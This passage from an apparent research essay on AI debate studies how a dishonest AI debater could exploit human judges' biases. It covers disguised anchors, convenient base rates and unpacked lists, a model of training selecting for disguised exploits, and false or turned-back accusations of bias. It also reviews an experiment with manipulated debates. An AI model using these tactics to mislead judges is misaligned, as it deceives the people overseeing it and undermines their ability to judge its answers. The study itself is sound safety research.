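Comparing cases may also help. In experiments Thompson describes in the 1989 article, students who saw several cases at once could tell which had the strongest blood evidence, but jurors who saw only one case could not judge how strong its evidence was. In one test, Bayes' rule gave a 64% chance of guilt in the strong case and 22% in the weak one, but the jurors' average estimates were 66% and 65%. An honest debater might therefore show the judge what the same test result would mean in a case with a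 higher base rate or rarer false alarms.

Kaye and colleagues suggest something similar for prosecutors, a table of what a match implies for a range of starting probabilities. For the disease test at the beginning of this section, it would look like this:

| Base rate | Chance of disease after a positive test |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 20% | 82% |

The probability that the patient has the disease passes 50% when the base rate is about 5.3%, or 1 in 19. A judge choosing between "probably" and "probably not" only has to decide whether the base rate is above or below that figure. The opponent can still argue that this patient belongs to a group where the disease is more common, but then has to show that it is more than five times as common as the honest debater said.

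## How an opponent can hide the manipulation

An opponent who expects a charge of base-rate neglect can avoid it by stating a base rate from a group in which the disease is common. The charge is then false, but the judge may still reach the wrong answer. A rebuttal that names a bias works only if the judge recognizes that error in the opponent's argument, so an opponent who expects the rebuttal has a reason to make the error harder to recognize. In the Tarrow dispute, the difference might sound like this.

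| Error | Opponent not expecting a rebuttal | Opponent expecting one |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | "Would you put the chance of fraud above or below 90%?" | "I put it at 87.3%, after correcting the program's catch rate for the company's size and its loan." |
| Base-rate neglect | "The program catches eight cheats in ten." | "Among trucking companies with a loan to renew, one in five cheats." |
| Conjunction error | "A finance director who needed the loan booked April's sales early." | The loan in one turn, the director in the next, the early sales in a third |

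### A number with a reason

The 87.3% looks like the result of a calculation. *The too-much precision effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 49 studies of precise anchors published by March 2016 found that more precise numbers influenced judgments more strongly. One explanation is that a precise figure makes the person offering it seem better informed. Loschelder and colleagues suspected that precision increases a number's influence on experts only up to a point, and tested this in five experiments with 1,320 experts and amateurs.

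In one study, researchers asked 179 mechanics and car salespeople the most they would pay for a year-old Peugeot. Both groups know cars, but mechanics rarely negotiate a sale.

| Asking price | Mechanics would pay | Salespeople would pay |
|---|---|---|
| €28,000 | €21,875 | €22,447 |
| €27,830 or €28,170 | €23,285 | €23,931 |
| €27,837.63 or €28,162.37 | €23,586 | €20,929 |
| €27,837.63 or €28,162.37, with a reason | €24,222 | €23,350 |

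The salespeople distrusted a price that ran to cents until the seller explained that it was an expert's appraisal, corrected for dealer inspections, a small scratch and long-distance use. The seller did not give the appraisal or the size of each correction, so nobody could check the result. Each average comes from only about 20 people, so the exact figures are rough, and a similar experiment with recruiters gave a weaker result. A debate judge is probably more like the mechanics than the salespeople, because someone who knows less than both debaters may not know how precise an honest estimate can be.

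People sometimes accept a reason that contains no information. In one experiment, 60% of people at a photocopier let a stranger with five pages to copy go first, but more than 90% did when the stranger added "because I have to make copies". The advantage faded when the stranger had 20 pages, so a judge with more at stake may be harder to satisfy.

In *Time Is Money*, Campbell, Chao and Robertson (2017) tested how mock jurors respond to a damages figure backed by a reason. Campbell's team had also run the 2016 mock trial of replies to a $5 million demand. This time 732 people watched a 40-minute film of a malpractice trial and decided individually whether the doctor had been negligent and, if so, how much to award for pain. In some versions, the plaintiff's lawyer asked for $5 million. In some, the lawyer made a per-diem argument, which divides suffering into units of time, and pointed out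 that the patient's remaining 9.5 years came to 4,979,520 minutes of pain. In versions that combined the two, the lawyer asked for a dollar a minute.

| Closing argument | Jurors who found negligence | Their average award |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 51.1% | $473,000 |
| Minutes only | 56.6% | $714,000 |
| $5 million only | 50.8% | $1,888,000 |
| Both | 61.1% | $2,042,000 |

The $5 million demand raised awards by about $1.4 million but did not help the plaintiff win. Counting the minutes raised the share of jurors who found negligence from 50.9% to 59.0%. Awards were also about $196,000 higher, but that difference could easily be chance, and the experiment was too small to rule out a real effect.

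The win rate is the more relevant result for a debate, where the judge picks a side. It is also the stranger result, because how long a patient will suffer has no bearing on whether the doctor was careless. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the argument about minutes may have let the plaintiff explain a large request. But it seemed to help even when the lawyer requested no sum, and the experiment was not designed to find out why.

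If an honest debater calls the $5 million an anchor, the opponent can reply that it is a dollar a minute, and the multiplication is correct. The only invented number is the dollar rate. At ten cents a minute, the same multiplication gives about $500,000, and the lawyer gives no reason to price a minute of pain at a dollar rather than ten cents. The useful rebuttal is therefore to identify the unjustified input and show how much the answer depends on it.

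Converting the figure into other units may also weaken its effect. McAuliff and Bornstein (2010), in *All anchors are not created equal*, gave 180 people a case in which the plaintiff requested about $175,000 for two years of suffering. The request raised awards when the lawyer stated it as a lump sum or as $10 an hour, but not as $7,300 a month. McAuliff and Bornstein suspected that $10 an hour sounded like a wage. Units also affected experienced judges in another experiment. Those who sentenced a defendant in years gave 9.7 years on average, while those who sentenced the same defendant in months gave 66.4 months, or about five and a half years.

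### A base rate from a convenient group

In the disease test from the previous section, a patient who tests positive has about a 15% chance of having the disease if the base rate is 1%. Suppose the opponent says that a specialist referred this patient, and that 10% of such patients have the disease. The chance rises to about 67%, which changes the verdict from "probably not" to "probably", although both base rates may be accurate. The patient belongs to the group of everyone who takes the test, the group of specialist referrals, and many others, such as people over 60 or residents of a particular town. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among these groups the reference-class problem. A judge can apply Bayes' rule correctly to any of their base rates, but the rules of probability don't determine which group is the right one.

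The honest debater cannot simply insist on the 1%. If specialists refer patients because they have noticed real symptoms, the opponent's 10% is the better starting point. In *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (2010), the philosopher Isaac Levi criticizes an earlier review for paying too little attention to the difference between being permitted and being required to adopt a base rate as one's own probability. By that distinction, an opponent who quotes the 10% has shown at most that the judge is permitted to use it.

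Levi also mentions that the choice of group affects how precisely its base rate is known. A narrow group may resemble the patient more closely but offer fewer cases to count. If the 1% comes from 100 sick people among 10,000, the true rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%, and the patient's chance of disease is between about 13% and 18%. If the 10% comes from 5 sick people among 50, the true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 21%, which puts the chance of disease between 43% and 83%. An honest debater who asks how many patients the 10% comes from may therefore show the judge that it leaves this patient's chance of disease very uncertain.

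Some choices of group are plainly wrong. Suppose the opponent takes the base rate from patients whom a clinic called back after this same test. The base rate in that group is already about 15%. Putting 15% into the formula together with the positive result counts the test twice and gives about 77%. The honest debater can prove this is a mistake without settling which group is best. The debater can also ask whether the test still catches 90% of cases and gives false alarms for only 5% of people without the disease in the new group, since patients sent by specialists may have other illnesses that interfere with the test.

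### One possibility in many parts

The conjunction rule is easiest to apply when the judge sees "fraud by a desperate finance director" next to "fraud". An opponent can hide the conjunction by adding the loan, the director and the early sales in separate turns, so that no single statement joins them. The honest debater can then combine the claims in one sentence and count the companies for which they are all true, as with the four-step story about Tarrow.

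A list joined by "or" is harder to answer. "Tarrow booked sales early, hid debts, invented customers or falsified its accounts in some other way" describes the same event as "Tarrow falsified its accounts". The two must be equally probable, so the longer version breaks no rule of probability, but it may still seem more likely.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed an explanation. In their account, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description brings to mind some amount of evidence, which they call its support. Narens, in *A Foundation for Support Theory Based on a Non-Boolean Event Space*, gives the central equation, where s stands for support:

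P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Describing A in parts, which psychologists call unpacking, can raise s(A) by reminding people of possibilities they overlooked or by making familiar ones more vivid. Suppose the support for fraud at Tarrow is 2 and the support for innocence is 3, so the judge puts the chance of fraud at 2/5, or 40%. If a list of ways to cheat doubles the support for fraud, the estimate rises to 4/7, or 57%, and the verdict changes without any new fact about Tarrow.

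In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the theory on 59 physicians at Stanford. All of them read the same description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest had a longer list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. Physicians with the short list gave "none of the above" 50% on average and gastroenteritis 31%. Those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" 69% in total, and gastroenteritis 16%.

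Attorneys do this too. Narens describes a 1997 survey in which 200 attorneys each judged the probability of one possible outcome of Paula Jones's lawsuit against President Clinton. The median estimate that the case would end without a verdict was 75%, but the medians for the four ways this could happen added up to 129%. Settlement alone received 85%, more than the category that contained it. If a judge has estimated the parts separately, the honest debater can point out that they add up to too much. This objection is as certain as the conjunction rule.

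Narens describes the evidence as "much weaker" when a single claim contains the whole list, as it would in the Tarrow dispute. Redelmeier and colleagues do report one such case, in which 148 medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. Among those whose description named five possible diagnoses, 32% recommended a head scan, compared with 20% of those whose description named only sinusitis. But unpacking can also backfire, as in one experiment where students thought "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" less likely than "death from a natural cause", perhaps because the unusual examples drew attention away from more common ones.

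*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* mostly replicated a set of 2003 experiments, though with weaker effects. It found that small changes in wording shift people's estimates by suggesting a different way to divide up the possibilities.

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking the alternative as well. In the Tarrow example, a list of innocent reasons for the program's flag might double the support for innocence from 3 to 6, which would return the estimate to 4/10, or 40%. Like a counter-anchor, the list lowers the estimate whether or not the company is innocent. It is more informative if the honest debater also says how common the innocent explanations are, for example that 98 of every 114 companies the program flags have not cheated.

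### What training would select for

A debater does not have to plan to hide its manipulation. In debate training, a system argues many times, and whatever wins becomes more frequent. If the honest debater learns to name obvious exploits and those exploits start to lose, the ones that remain will tend to look like good arguments.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose 90% of a dishonest debater's exploits are obvious and 10% are disguised. Before anyone names a bias, obvious exploits win 50% of debates and disguised ones 40%, so training favors the obvious ones. The honest debater then learns to name them, and their win rate falls to 20%. Suppose each round of training adjusts the mix by this rule:

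new share = old share × win rate / average win rate

| Rounds of training after naming begins | Disguised share of exploits | Debates that exploits win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 22% |
| 1 | 18% | 24% |
| 2 | 31% | 26% |
| 4 | 64% | 33% |
| 8 | 97% | 39% |

Exploits won 49% of debates before the honest debater began naming the bias. Naming it seems to have cut this by 27 points at first, but after eight rounds the reduction was only 10 points. Researchers who tested the rebuttal only on exploits from before it was introduced would greatly overestimate its value.

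The studies above do not confirm this reasoning. Kovařík and Carey warn that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, much as it might exploit one in the software that runs the debate, but their work is theoretical and they trained no debaters. Researchers wrote the material for the experiments on prices, damages and diagnoses, so those experiments show that some disguised forms influence people, but not that a debater in training would discover them. A direct test would train some dishonest debaters against opponents that name biases and others against opponents that don't, then compare the exploits each group uses.

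### What concealment costs

In the model, the value of naming the bias depends on how often disguised exploits win. If they won 22% of debates instead of 40%, training would still favor them over obvious exploits, but exploits as a whole would never win more than 22%. Naming the bias would then keep nearly all the value it seemed to have at first.

There is some evidence that disguising a manipulation weakens it. The salespeople offered less for the car when the price was too precise, and stating a request as a monthly amount removed its effect on awards. In *Negotiation as a Form of Persuasion* (2011), Maaravi, Ganzach and Pazy found that when counterarguments were easy to think of, negotiators who gave reasons for their first offer did worse than those who gave none. In a debate, the other debater can supply the counterarguments, so a weak reason may hurt the manipulator's case more than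 a number given alone.

A disguise also gives the honest debater something to refute. The honest debater can ask for the records behind a claim like "one in five cheats", whereas the question "above or below 90%?" makes no claim to check. If both debaters are copies of the same system, the honest one should be able to think of any trick the other can, and training against disguised exploits gives it practice in answering them. In the model, this would lower the 40% win rate.

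But honest debaters also need precise figures, narrow reference groups and lists of possibilities, so a judge who learns to distrust these forms will reject good arguments along with bad ones. An honest debater therefore has to show what is wrong with the opponent's particular figure or group, which may take longer than the opponent took to state it.

Kovařík and Carey include this difficulty in their model. They add an unlikely problem to the question that would make the true answer false, and an equally unlikely fact that would remove the problem. In the case they consider, both are real. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's estimate drops to zero, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fact that removes it. In a harsher version, the rebuttal takes several turns, so an honest debater who knows exactly what the opponent is doing can still run out of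 time. In the disease dispute, the opponent needs one sentence to say that 10% of referred patients are sick. The honest debater may need one turn to ask how many patients that figure comes from, another to check whether it counts the test twice, and a third to ask whether the test is as accurate for referred patients.

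## False accusations of bias and accusations turned back

A dishonest debater can also use up the honest side's time by accusing it of bias. In the Tarrow dispute, the honest debater shows that 16 of 114 flagged companies are cheating and puts the chance of fraud at 14%. The dishonest debater replies: "That 14% is an anchor. My opponent wants you to judge Tarrow by what other companies did, and to neglect the evidence about this one."

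The charge of neglect is false, because the calculation includes the program's flag, which raises the chance of fraud from 2% to 14%. The charge of anchoring is harder to deny, since a correct number can pull an estimate toward it just as an arbitrary one can. Both charges took a few seconds and no research, and a debater could make them against almost any statistic. The honest debater needs more time to show the judge where the flag enters the calculation.

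Judges may also be quick to believe such charges. Pronin writes that people recognize and even overestimate bias in others but miss their own because of the bias blind spot. To agree with an honest debater who says "the 90% has raised your estimate", the judge has to admit a personal error. Believing the returned accusation is probably easier, because the judge only has to think badly of a debater.

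### What an accusation is worth

Suppose a debater uses an exploit with probability p. The opponent accuses that debater of it with probability h if the debater is guilty, and with probability f if the debater is innocent. By Bayes' rule,

P(guilty | accused) = ph / [ph + (1 − p)f]

An accusation multiplies the odds of guilt by h / f, where h is the rate at which debaters accuse the guilty and f is the rate at which they accuse the innocent. If the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and the judge learns nothing from the accusation.

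| p | h | f | Chance of guilt after an accusation | Chance of guilt if nobody accuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 67% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 94% | 42% |

The chance of guilt rises from 50% to 89% entirely because false accusations are rarer, which could be achieved, for example, by checking each accusation and penalizing those that fail. The third row has the same h and f as the second but fewer exploits, and the chance of guilt falls to 67%. A judge who remembers that accusations are usually right but forgets how rare exploits are is neglecting the base rate.

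The judge also has to know the current value of f. If judges start to believe accusations, a dishonest debater gains from making more of them, and training will tend to raise f. A judge who still assumes that f is 0.1 when it has risen to 0.8 will be 89% sure of guilt after an accusation that provides no evidence of it.

A returned accusation can do more damage than a false one made alone. Suppose exactly one of the two debaters is using an exploit, the judge has no idea which, and each decides whether to accuse without regard to what the other does. With h = 0.8 and f = 0.1, a single unanswered accusation makes the accused debater about 97% likely to be the guilty one:

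h(1 − f) / [h(1 − f) + f(1 − h)] = 0.72 / 0.74 ≈ 97%

If the debaters accuse each other, one charge is true and the other is false, whichever debater is guilty. The probability of seeing both charges is h × f either way, so the judge's probability that a given debater is guilty returns to 50%, however rare false accusations are.

That result depends on the judge treating the counter-accusation as an independent opinion. If every accused debater makes a counter-accusation, guilty or not, it carries no information and the judge should ignore it, which leaves the chance of guilt at 89% based on the original accusation. A judge who knows how debaters usually respond to an accusation is therefore much harder to confuse than one who only sees two debaters calling each other biased.

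An accusation turned back on the accuser is sometimes true. An honest debater who answers an anchor with a counter-anchor has also given the judge an anchor, and the opponent can accurately say so.

### Which errors allow a check

To lower f, the judge needs a way to tell when an accusation is false. The three probability errors differ a good deal in what the judge can check.

| Error | A false accusation | What the judge can check | What remains in dispute |
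|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction error | "My opponent's innocent story has too many parts" | Whether the debater rated "A and B" above A | Little, once both claims are stated clearly |
| Base-rate neglect | "My opponent left out the base rate" | Whether the calculation includes one | Which group should supply it |
| Anchoring | "That 14% is an anchor" | Where the 14% came from | Whether it has moved the judge anyway |

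A charge of conjunction error is the easiest to check. The honest debater in the Tarrow dispute claims only that the company probably did not cheat. The company's innocence does not require any particular explanation of the flag, so the debater has not rated a detailed story as more probable than a simpler one. The judge can confirm this from the transcript alone.

When a debater is accused of base-rate neglect, the judge can check whether the argument includes a base rate. A debater who counted 20 cheating companies in 1,000 has plainly used one, and a debater who counted the 16 that the program flagged has plainly used the evidence on the particular case. But the accuser can still object that the base rate was for the wrong companies, which is the reference-class problem.

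There is hardly any way to check an accusation of anchoring. The judge can ask for the calculation behind a number and should be suspicious if there is none. But even a good calculation doesn't prove that the number did not influence the judge, so nobody can refute the accusation completely. An accusation of anchoring without evidence should therefore count for little, whichever side makes it.

If judges uphold a charge of conjunction error only when the transcript contains two probabilities in the wrong order, they will reject most false charges but also many true ones. They would reject a true charge against the dishonest debater who described a desperate finance director, for example, because that debater never said the story was more likely than fraud. The last row of the earlier table describes a test this strict. A charge that passes it is right 94% of the time, but when no charge succeeds,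 the chance of an exploit is still 42%.

### Naming the technique

Outside AI debate, there is some evidence that naming an opponent's technique works. In six online experiments published in 2019, two psychologists in Germany tested ways to answer people who deny established science. The 1,773 participants heard or read a discussion in which a speaker argued against a vaccine or, in one experiment, against action on climate change. Depending on the version, an advocate for science gave the relevant facts, exposed the speaker's technique, did both or was absent.

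In one version, the speaker demanded that a vaccine be 100% safe. The advocate called this an impossible expectation and explained that no medical product meets it, including aspirin. Exposing the technique reduced the damage to people's attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations, and to their intention to get vaccinated or act on climate change by the same amount. Giving the facts reduced the damage by 0.21 for attitudes and 0.33 for intentions. Doing both was not reliably better than doing either alone.

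This is the most encouraging evidence for a bias-naming rebuttal, because exposing the technique worked about as well as replying on the substance. But the advocate named the technique and also explained why the demand was unreasonable, whereas saying "that's an anchor" only names it. The advocate also only limited the damage, and in most of the experiments people ended up less favorable to the vaccine than before the discussion. The psychologists measured how persuasive people found the speakers and how much they knew about persuasion, but neither measure explained why the rebuttals worked.

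The experiments leave out false accusations, the part of the model that matters most, because the advocate was always right and the science denier always wrong. To find out whether people can tell true accusations from false ones, researchers would need to have the denier accuse an accurate advocate of using a misleading technique. The denier also never got to answer the advocate's accusation.

In *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, Schmid and Werner (2023) tested whether an advocate's tone affects how well a rebuttal works. They ran four experiments with 3,226 Americans, who read social media discussions about vaccines or genetically modified food. The advocate explained what was misleading and added facts, in either a neutral or a hostile tone. The rebuttal helped in both tones, and most of the effects of hostility were smaller than 0.2 standard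 deviations. Misinformation also remained effective when its author was hostile, so people did not reliably punish either side for rudeness.

Explaining why an argument is faulty may work better than answering it with an analogy. Little and Sulik (2025), in *How do you argue with a science denial meme?*, studied replies to the question of why there are still monkeys if evolution is true. Americans rated plain explanations of the faulty reasoning as easier to understand and more persuasive than analogies, whether or not they accepted evolution. These ratings don't show that the replies changed anyone's mind, though.

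Another line of research compares telling people about a bias with answering the misleading claim. *Enhancing misinformation correction* describes earlier work on belief perseverance, the tendency to keep a belief after learning that its basis was false. It calls the two approaches awareness training and counter-speech, and reports that both outperformed an older exercise in which people thought up explanations for every possibility before reading. As with the technique rebuttals, the person giving the warning had no opponent who could accuse them of bias in return.

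### Telling jurors about a tactic

Lawyers sometimes reveal damaging evidence about their own client before the other side can, a tactic called stealing thunder. Mock-trial experiments have found that this reduces the harm the evidence does. Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003), in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, found that the tactic worked even when the lawyer did nothing to play the evidence down, and that jurors reinterpreted the evidence as less damaging. The tactic worked equally well whether or not the opposing lawyer brought the evidence up again.

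The tactic stopped working when the opposing lawyer told jurors that it had been used on them. This is close to a bias-naming rebuttal, because the disclosure came from an opponent, as it would in a debate. The adjustment was also unusually simple, since jurors who learned why the evidence had seemed harmless could take it more seriously. A judge who learns about an anchor has to guess how far to move. A later experiment that varied whether readers were aware of the tactic did not produce the results its author predicted, so disclosure may not work everywhere.

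Dolnik and colleagues did not show that the disclosure made verdicts more accurate. Stealing thunder is a way of presenting true evidence, and an honest debater has good reasons to use it. If the honest debater volunteers that Tarrow's flag makes fraud seven times as likely, the dishonest debater can reply, "My opponent admitted that first so that you would think less of it." The judge may then give the flag more weight than it deserves, even though the honest debater has already counted it in full.

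The dishonest debater can steal thunder too, by opening with, "My opponent will tell you that my 90% is an anchor." When the honest debater makes that accusation, the judge has already heard it from the accused and may take it less seriously. If disclosure works for debaters as it did for jurors, the honest debater can point out this tactic as well. The debaters are then arguing about who is manipulating whom instead of discussing Tarrow.

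### What the accuser risks

In *When disagreement gets ugly* (2008), Kennedy and Pronin report that people see those who disagree with them as biased, and treat them more aggressively as a result. Prompting people to regard an adversary as biased was enough to produce this aggression. The aggression then made the people who showed it look more biased themselves and less worthy of cooperation, which could keep the conflict going.

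An AI debater need not take offense, but the judge may still conclude that the accuser is the biased one. Schmid and Werner found something similar on a smaller scale, in that hostility consistently made a message seem less competent, though it hardly changed how persuasive the message was. Losing the judge's respect may matter more in a debate, where the judge has to choose between two speakers and cannot check everything they say. An honest debater can reduce the risk by criticizing the calculation rather than the opponent's motives.

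Some training against manipulation could turn people against an honest accuser. In the browser game *Bad News*, players build a following by spreading misinformation and learn six common techniques for doing so. One of these techniques is discrediting opponents (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025, *Re-examining the bad news game*). A judge who has learned to treat this as a warning sign might distrust a debater who correctly says that the other side is exploiting a bias.

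### Better discrimination or more distrust

*Bad News* is a game that uses psychological inoculation, which exposes people to weakened misinformation or to the techniques behind it so that they will resist real misinformation. Inoculation researchers have reported that such games make people less likely to fall for false news. *Gamified inoculation reduces susceptibility to misinformation from political ingroups* (Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2024) reports this for news from outlets on a person's own political side.

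As with the warnings about persuasion, people who reject more false news may have become better at recognizing it or just more distrustful. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, separated these possibilities using signal detection theory. In this theory, each headline seems more or less true to the reader, who accepts those above some threshold. Becoming more suspicious raises the threshold without making the reader better at telling true headlines from false ones.

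Comparing percentages can hide the difference. Suppose people accept 95% of true headlines and 70% of false ones, and after playing a game they accept 74% and 32%. The gap has grown from 25 points to 42, which looks like an improvement. But the usual measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(share of true items accepted) − z(share of false items accepted)

where z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Here d′ is about 1.1 both before and after. The low threshold let in nearly all the true headlines and most of the false ones, so raising it removed more of the false. These people have become more suspicious and nothing else. The same could happen to a judge who accepts fewer exploits after hearing about biases.

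Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, using a version of this method that considers many thresholds at once. Where the true and false items were comparable, the games did not make people better at telling them apart, but did make them more likely to call any item false. The researchers also cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information lowered belief in both true and false headlines.

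Other researchers have found the same pattern. When four teams repeated one of the *Bad News* studies with more true posts, the game reduced belief in true posts about as much as belief in false ones. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These also made people more skeptical in general.

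Inoculation researchers have responded in two ways, one of which was to add feedback exercises to the games. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) did this in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, accepting that the games might affect people's view of real news. They report that the exercises improved players' ability to tell real news from misinformation, though Seabrooke and colleagues call the improvement negligible.

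The other response disputes the criticism. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell misinformation from reliable information, without making them more skeptical overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, considers this strong evidence but notes that all the data came from the research group's own studies. If those studies share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot, combining them will not remove it.

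A separate analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, reached the opposite conclusion using individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter but no better at telling true from false. Making people aware of biases, the closest of these methods to a bias-naming rebuttal, had no significant effect on either. Paying people for accuracy made them better at telling true from false without making them stricter.

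Seabrooke and colleagues' own experiment also supports the critics. An earlier study of 1,002 people in India had found a clear improvement after *Bad News*, but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same two sets to 150 Indian participants, reversing the order for about half of them, and the improvement disappeared. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average score was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after. Each test had only two true headlines and six false ones, and the study was too small to detect a very small benefit.

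The dispute is not settled, but warnings may cause general distrust, so they can't be assumed harmless. People may already be too skeptical. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 papers covering 194,438 participants and found that people were better at recognizing false news as false than true news as true.

Inoculation can help people spot false claims without the added suspicion of true ones that worries critics. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, people who had been taught to think about accuracy got slightly better at identifying false claims in favor of delaying climate action, by about 0.11 standard deviations. Their judgments of true claims did not change noticeably.

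Seabrooke and colleagues suggest why *Bad News* might not help people tell true news from false, and two of their reasons apply to debates. The game teaches players what false news looks like but teaches them little about true news. Some of the features it teaches are also common in accurate reporting, such as polarized language in reputable newspapers. Similarly, a judge who learns only to look out for precise percentages will have trouble telling an honest debater's figures from misleading ones. Showing the judge a sound percentage next to a misleading one, and explaining the difference, would address both problems.

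In a debate, a rebuttal that names a bias criticizes one argument, unlike the warnings in these studies, which applied to everything a person might read. That could keep the distrust from spreading. But an opponent who returns the accusation gives the judge a reason to doubt both sides, and the doubt may not hurt them equally. If a judge who trusts neither side falls back on "probably not", a dishonest debater defending that answer can win even if the judge doesn't believe the accusation.

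### A true accusation and a true conclusion

Even a justified charge of bias doesn't settle whether the accused person's claim is true. In an example from a training slide by Schmid (2023) on the techniques of science denial, a critic says that Schmid is young and wants a great career, so people should be skeptical when he claims that health communication works. Health communication could still work even if Schmid is as ambitious as the critic says.

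The same is true when the accusation concerns the argument. In the version of the Tarrow dispute where 20% of comparable companies cheat, the chance of fraud is 67%, so "probably" is the right answer. A debater could still argue for that answer by asking whether the chance is above or below 90% and describing a desperate finance director. The opponent would be right to call this an exploit, but would still be wrong to deny that Tarrow probably committed fraud.

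Catching a debater in an exploit may be indirect evidence about the answer, if debaters with a weak case use exploits more often. Suppose the judge starts with no view, and that 90% of debaters arguing for a false answer use exploits but only 10% of those arguing for a true one do. An exploit then makes it 90% likely that the debater's answer is false. But both debaters want to win, and training may teach the honest one the same tricks. If 60% of honest debaters use exploits, the figure falls to

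0.90 / (0.90 + 0.60) = 60%

The judge therefore does better to discard whatever the exploit added and decide on the remaining evidence. In the version of the dispute where one company in five cheats, this means ignoring the 90% and the finance director but keeping the flag. A judge who responds to a true accusation by discarding the flag as well goes back to 20% and gives the wrong answer.

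## Human and AI judges in tests of AI debate

Liu and colleagues directly tested how judges respond to manipulation in an AI debate. They gave rhetorical tricks equally often to the side with the true answer and the side with the false one, so they could separate the tricks' effect on judges from that of the truth.

### Detective debates with known culprits

The debates concerned four short mystery stories with published solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent character whom readers of the original puzzle had suspected most. Judges saw only the debate, not the story. Each debater retold the case with the emphasis that suited its side, accused its suspect, and then rebutted the other accusation. The debaters could not invent evidence, so, like the dishonest debater in the Tarrow dispute, they could mislead only with true statements.

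| Manipulation | What the debater did |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one fact from the opening as the standard for weighing everything else |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as treating two explanations as the only ones possible |
| Jargon | Described ordinary evidence in legal or technical language |
| Verbosity | Added a further reason, with its own facts and explanation |

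For each of four stories, Liu and colleagues made one unmanipulated debate and two versions of each of four manipulations for each side, for a total of 68 debates. They recruited 400 people online, who each judged one debate and earned a small bonus for picking the culprit. After removing people who failed a check or read implausibly fast, they had 369 judges.

| Who manipulated | Judges | Chose the first speaker |
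|---|---|---|
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

The first speaker's share was 17.2 points higher when the first speaker used manipulation than when the second did. Half of that, 8.6 points, is the average shift toward the side using manipulation (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Halving assumes that manipulation helps both speakers about equally. In the raw figures, only the second speaker gained from it, and the first did slightly better when neither side manipulated. But the first speaker's share without manipulation, 70.8%, comes from just 72 judges and could be wrong by about 10 points either way.

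The four manipulations had estimated effects of between 7 and 11 points. The estimate for anchoring was 9.2 points, with an interval from −2.4 to 20.4. No single effect was statistically significant, since only about 75 judges saw each manipulation, and there was no sign that the four differed in strength. Verbosity had the largest estimate, 11.1 points, but the verbose debater did offer more evidence, and a judge who gives weight to a second relevant reason is not clearly making a mistake.

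The judges were right only about 51% of the time, whether or not anyone was manipulating them. People who are close to guessing may be easier to sway than people who have found decisive evidence, so the shift could be smaller in debates that judges understand better. Judges were right more often when the culprit's accuser spoke first (63% against 41%). Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but each story had a fixed order, so the comparison is between two stories and two others, and the stories differed a good deal in difficulty.

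### Who noticed the manipulation

After the verdict, the judges answered questions about bias. Of the 297 who had read a manipulated debate, 55% said they had noticed biased debating, but so did 49% of those who had read an unmanipulated one. This corresponds to a d′, the measure of discrimination used earlier, of about 0.17, which is close to guessing, and a difference this small could easily be chance. Only 88 of the 297 (30%) correctly named the manipulated side, and 33 (11%) correctly named the type of manipulation. Among the 74 who had read an anchoring debate, 6 correctly named the type.

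So most judges would need someone to point out the manipulation. Whether they would then resist it is harder to say. The 88 judges who named the right side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% of the others (p = 0.014), which seems to show that recognizing a manipulation weakens it. But the same counts support a different explanation:

| Verdict | Judges | Later named the manipulated side as more biased |
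|---|---|---|
| Against the manipulated side | 123 | 46 (37%) |
| For the manipulated side | 174 | 42 (24%) |

Judges were asked about bias after they gave their verdicts, so the experiment cannot show whether recognizing bias changed the verdict. A judge who has just rejected a side may look back on its arguments as biased, since people tend to see bias in those they disagree with. But asking earlier would have prompted judges to look for bias. A better test would let the opposing debater name the manipulation in a randomly chosen subset of debates.

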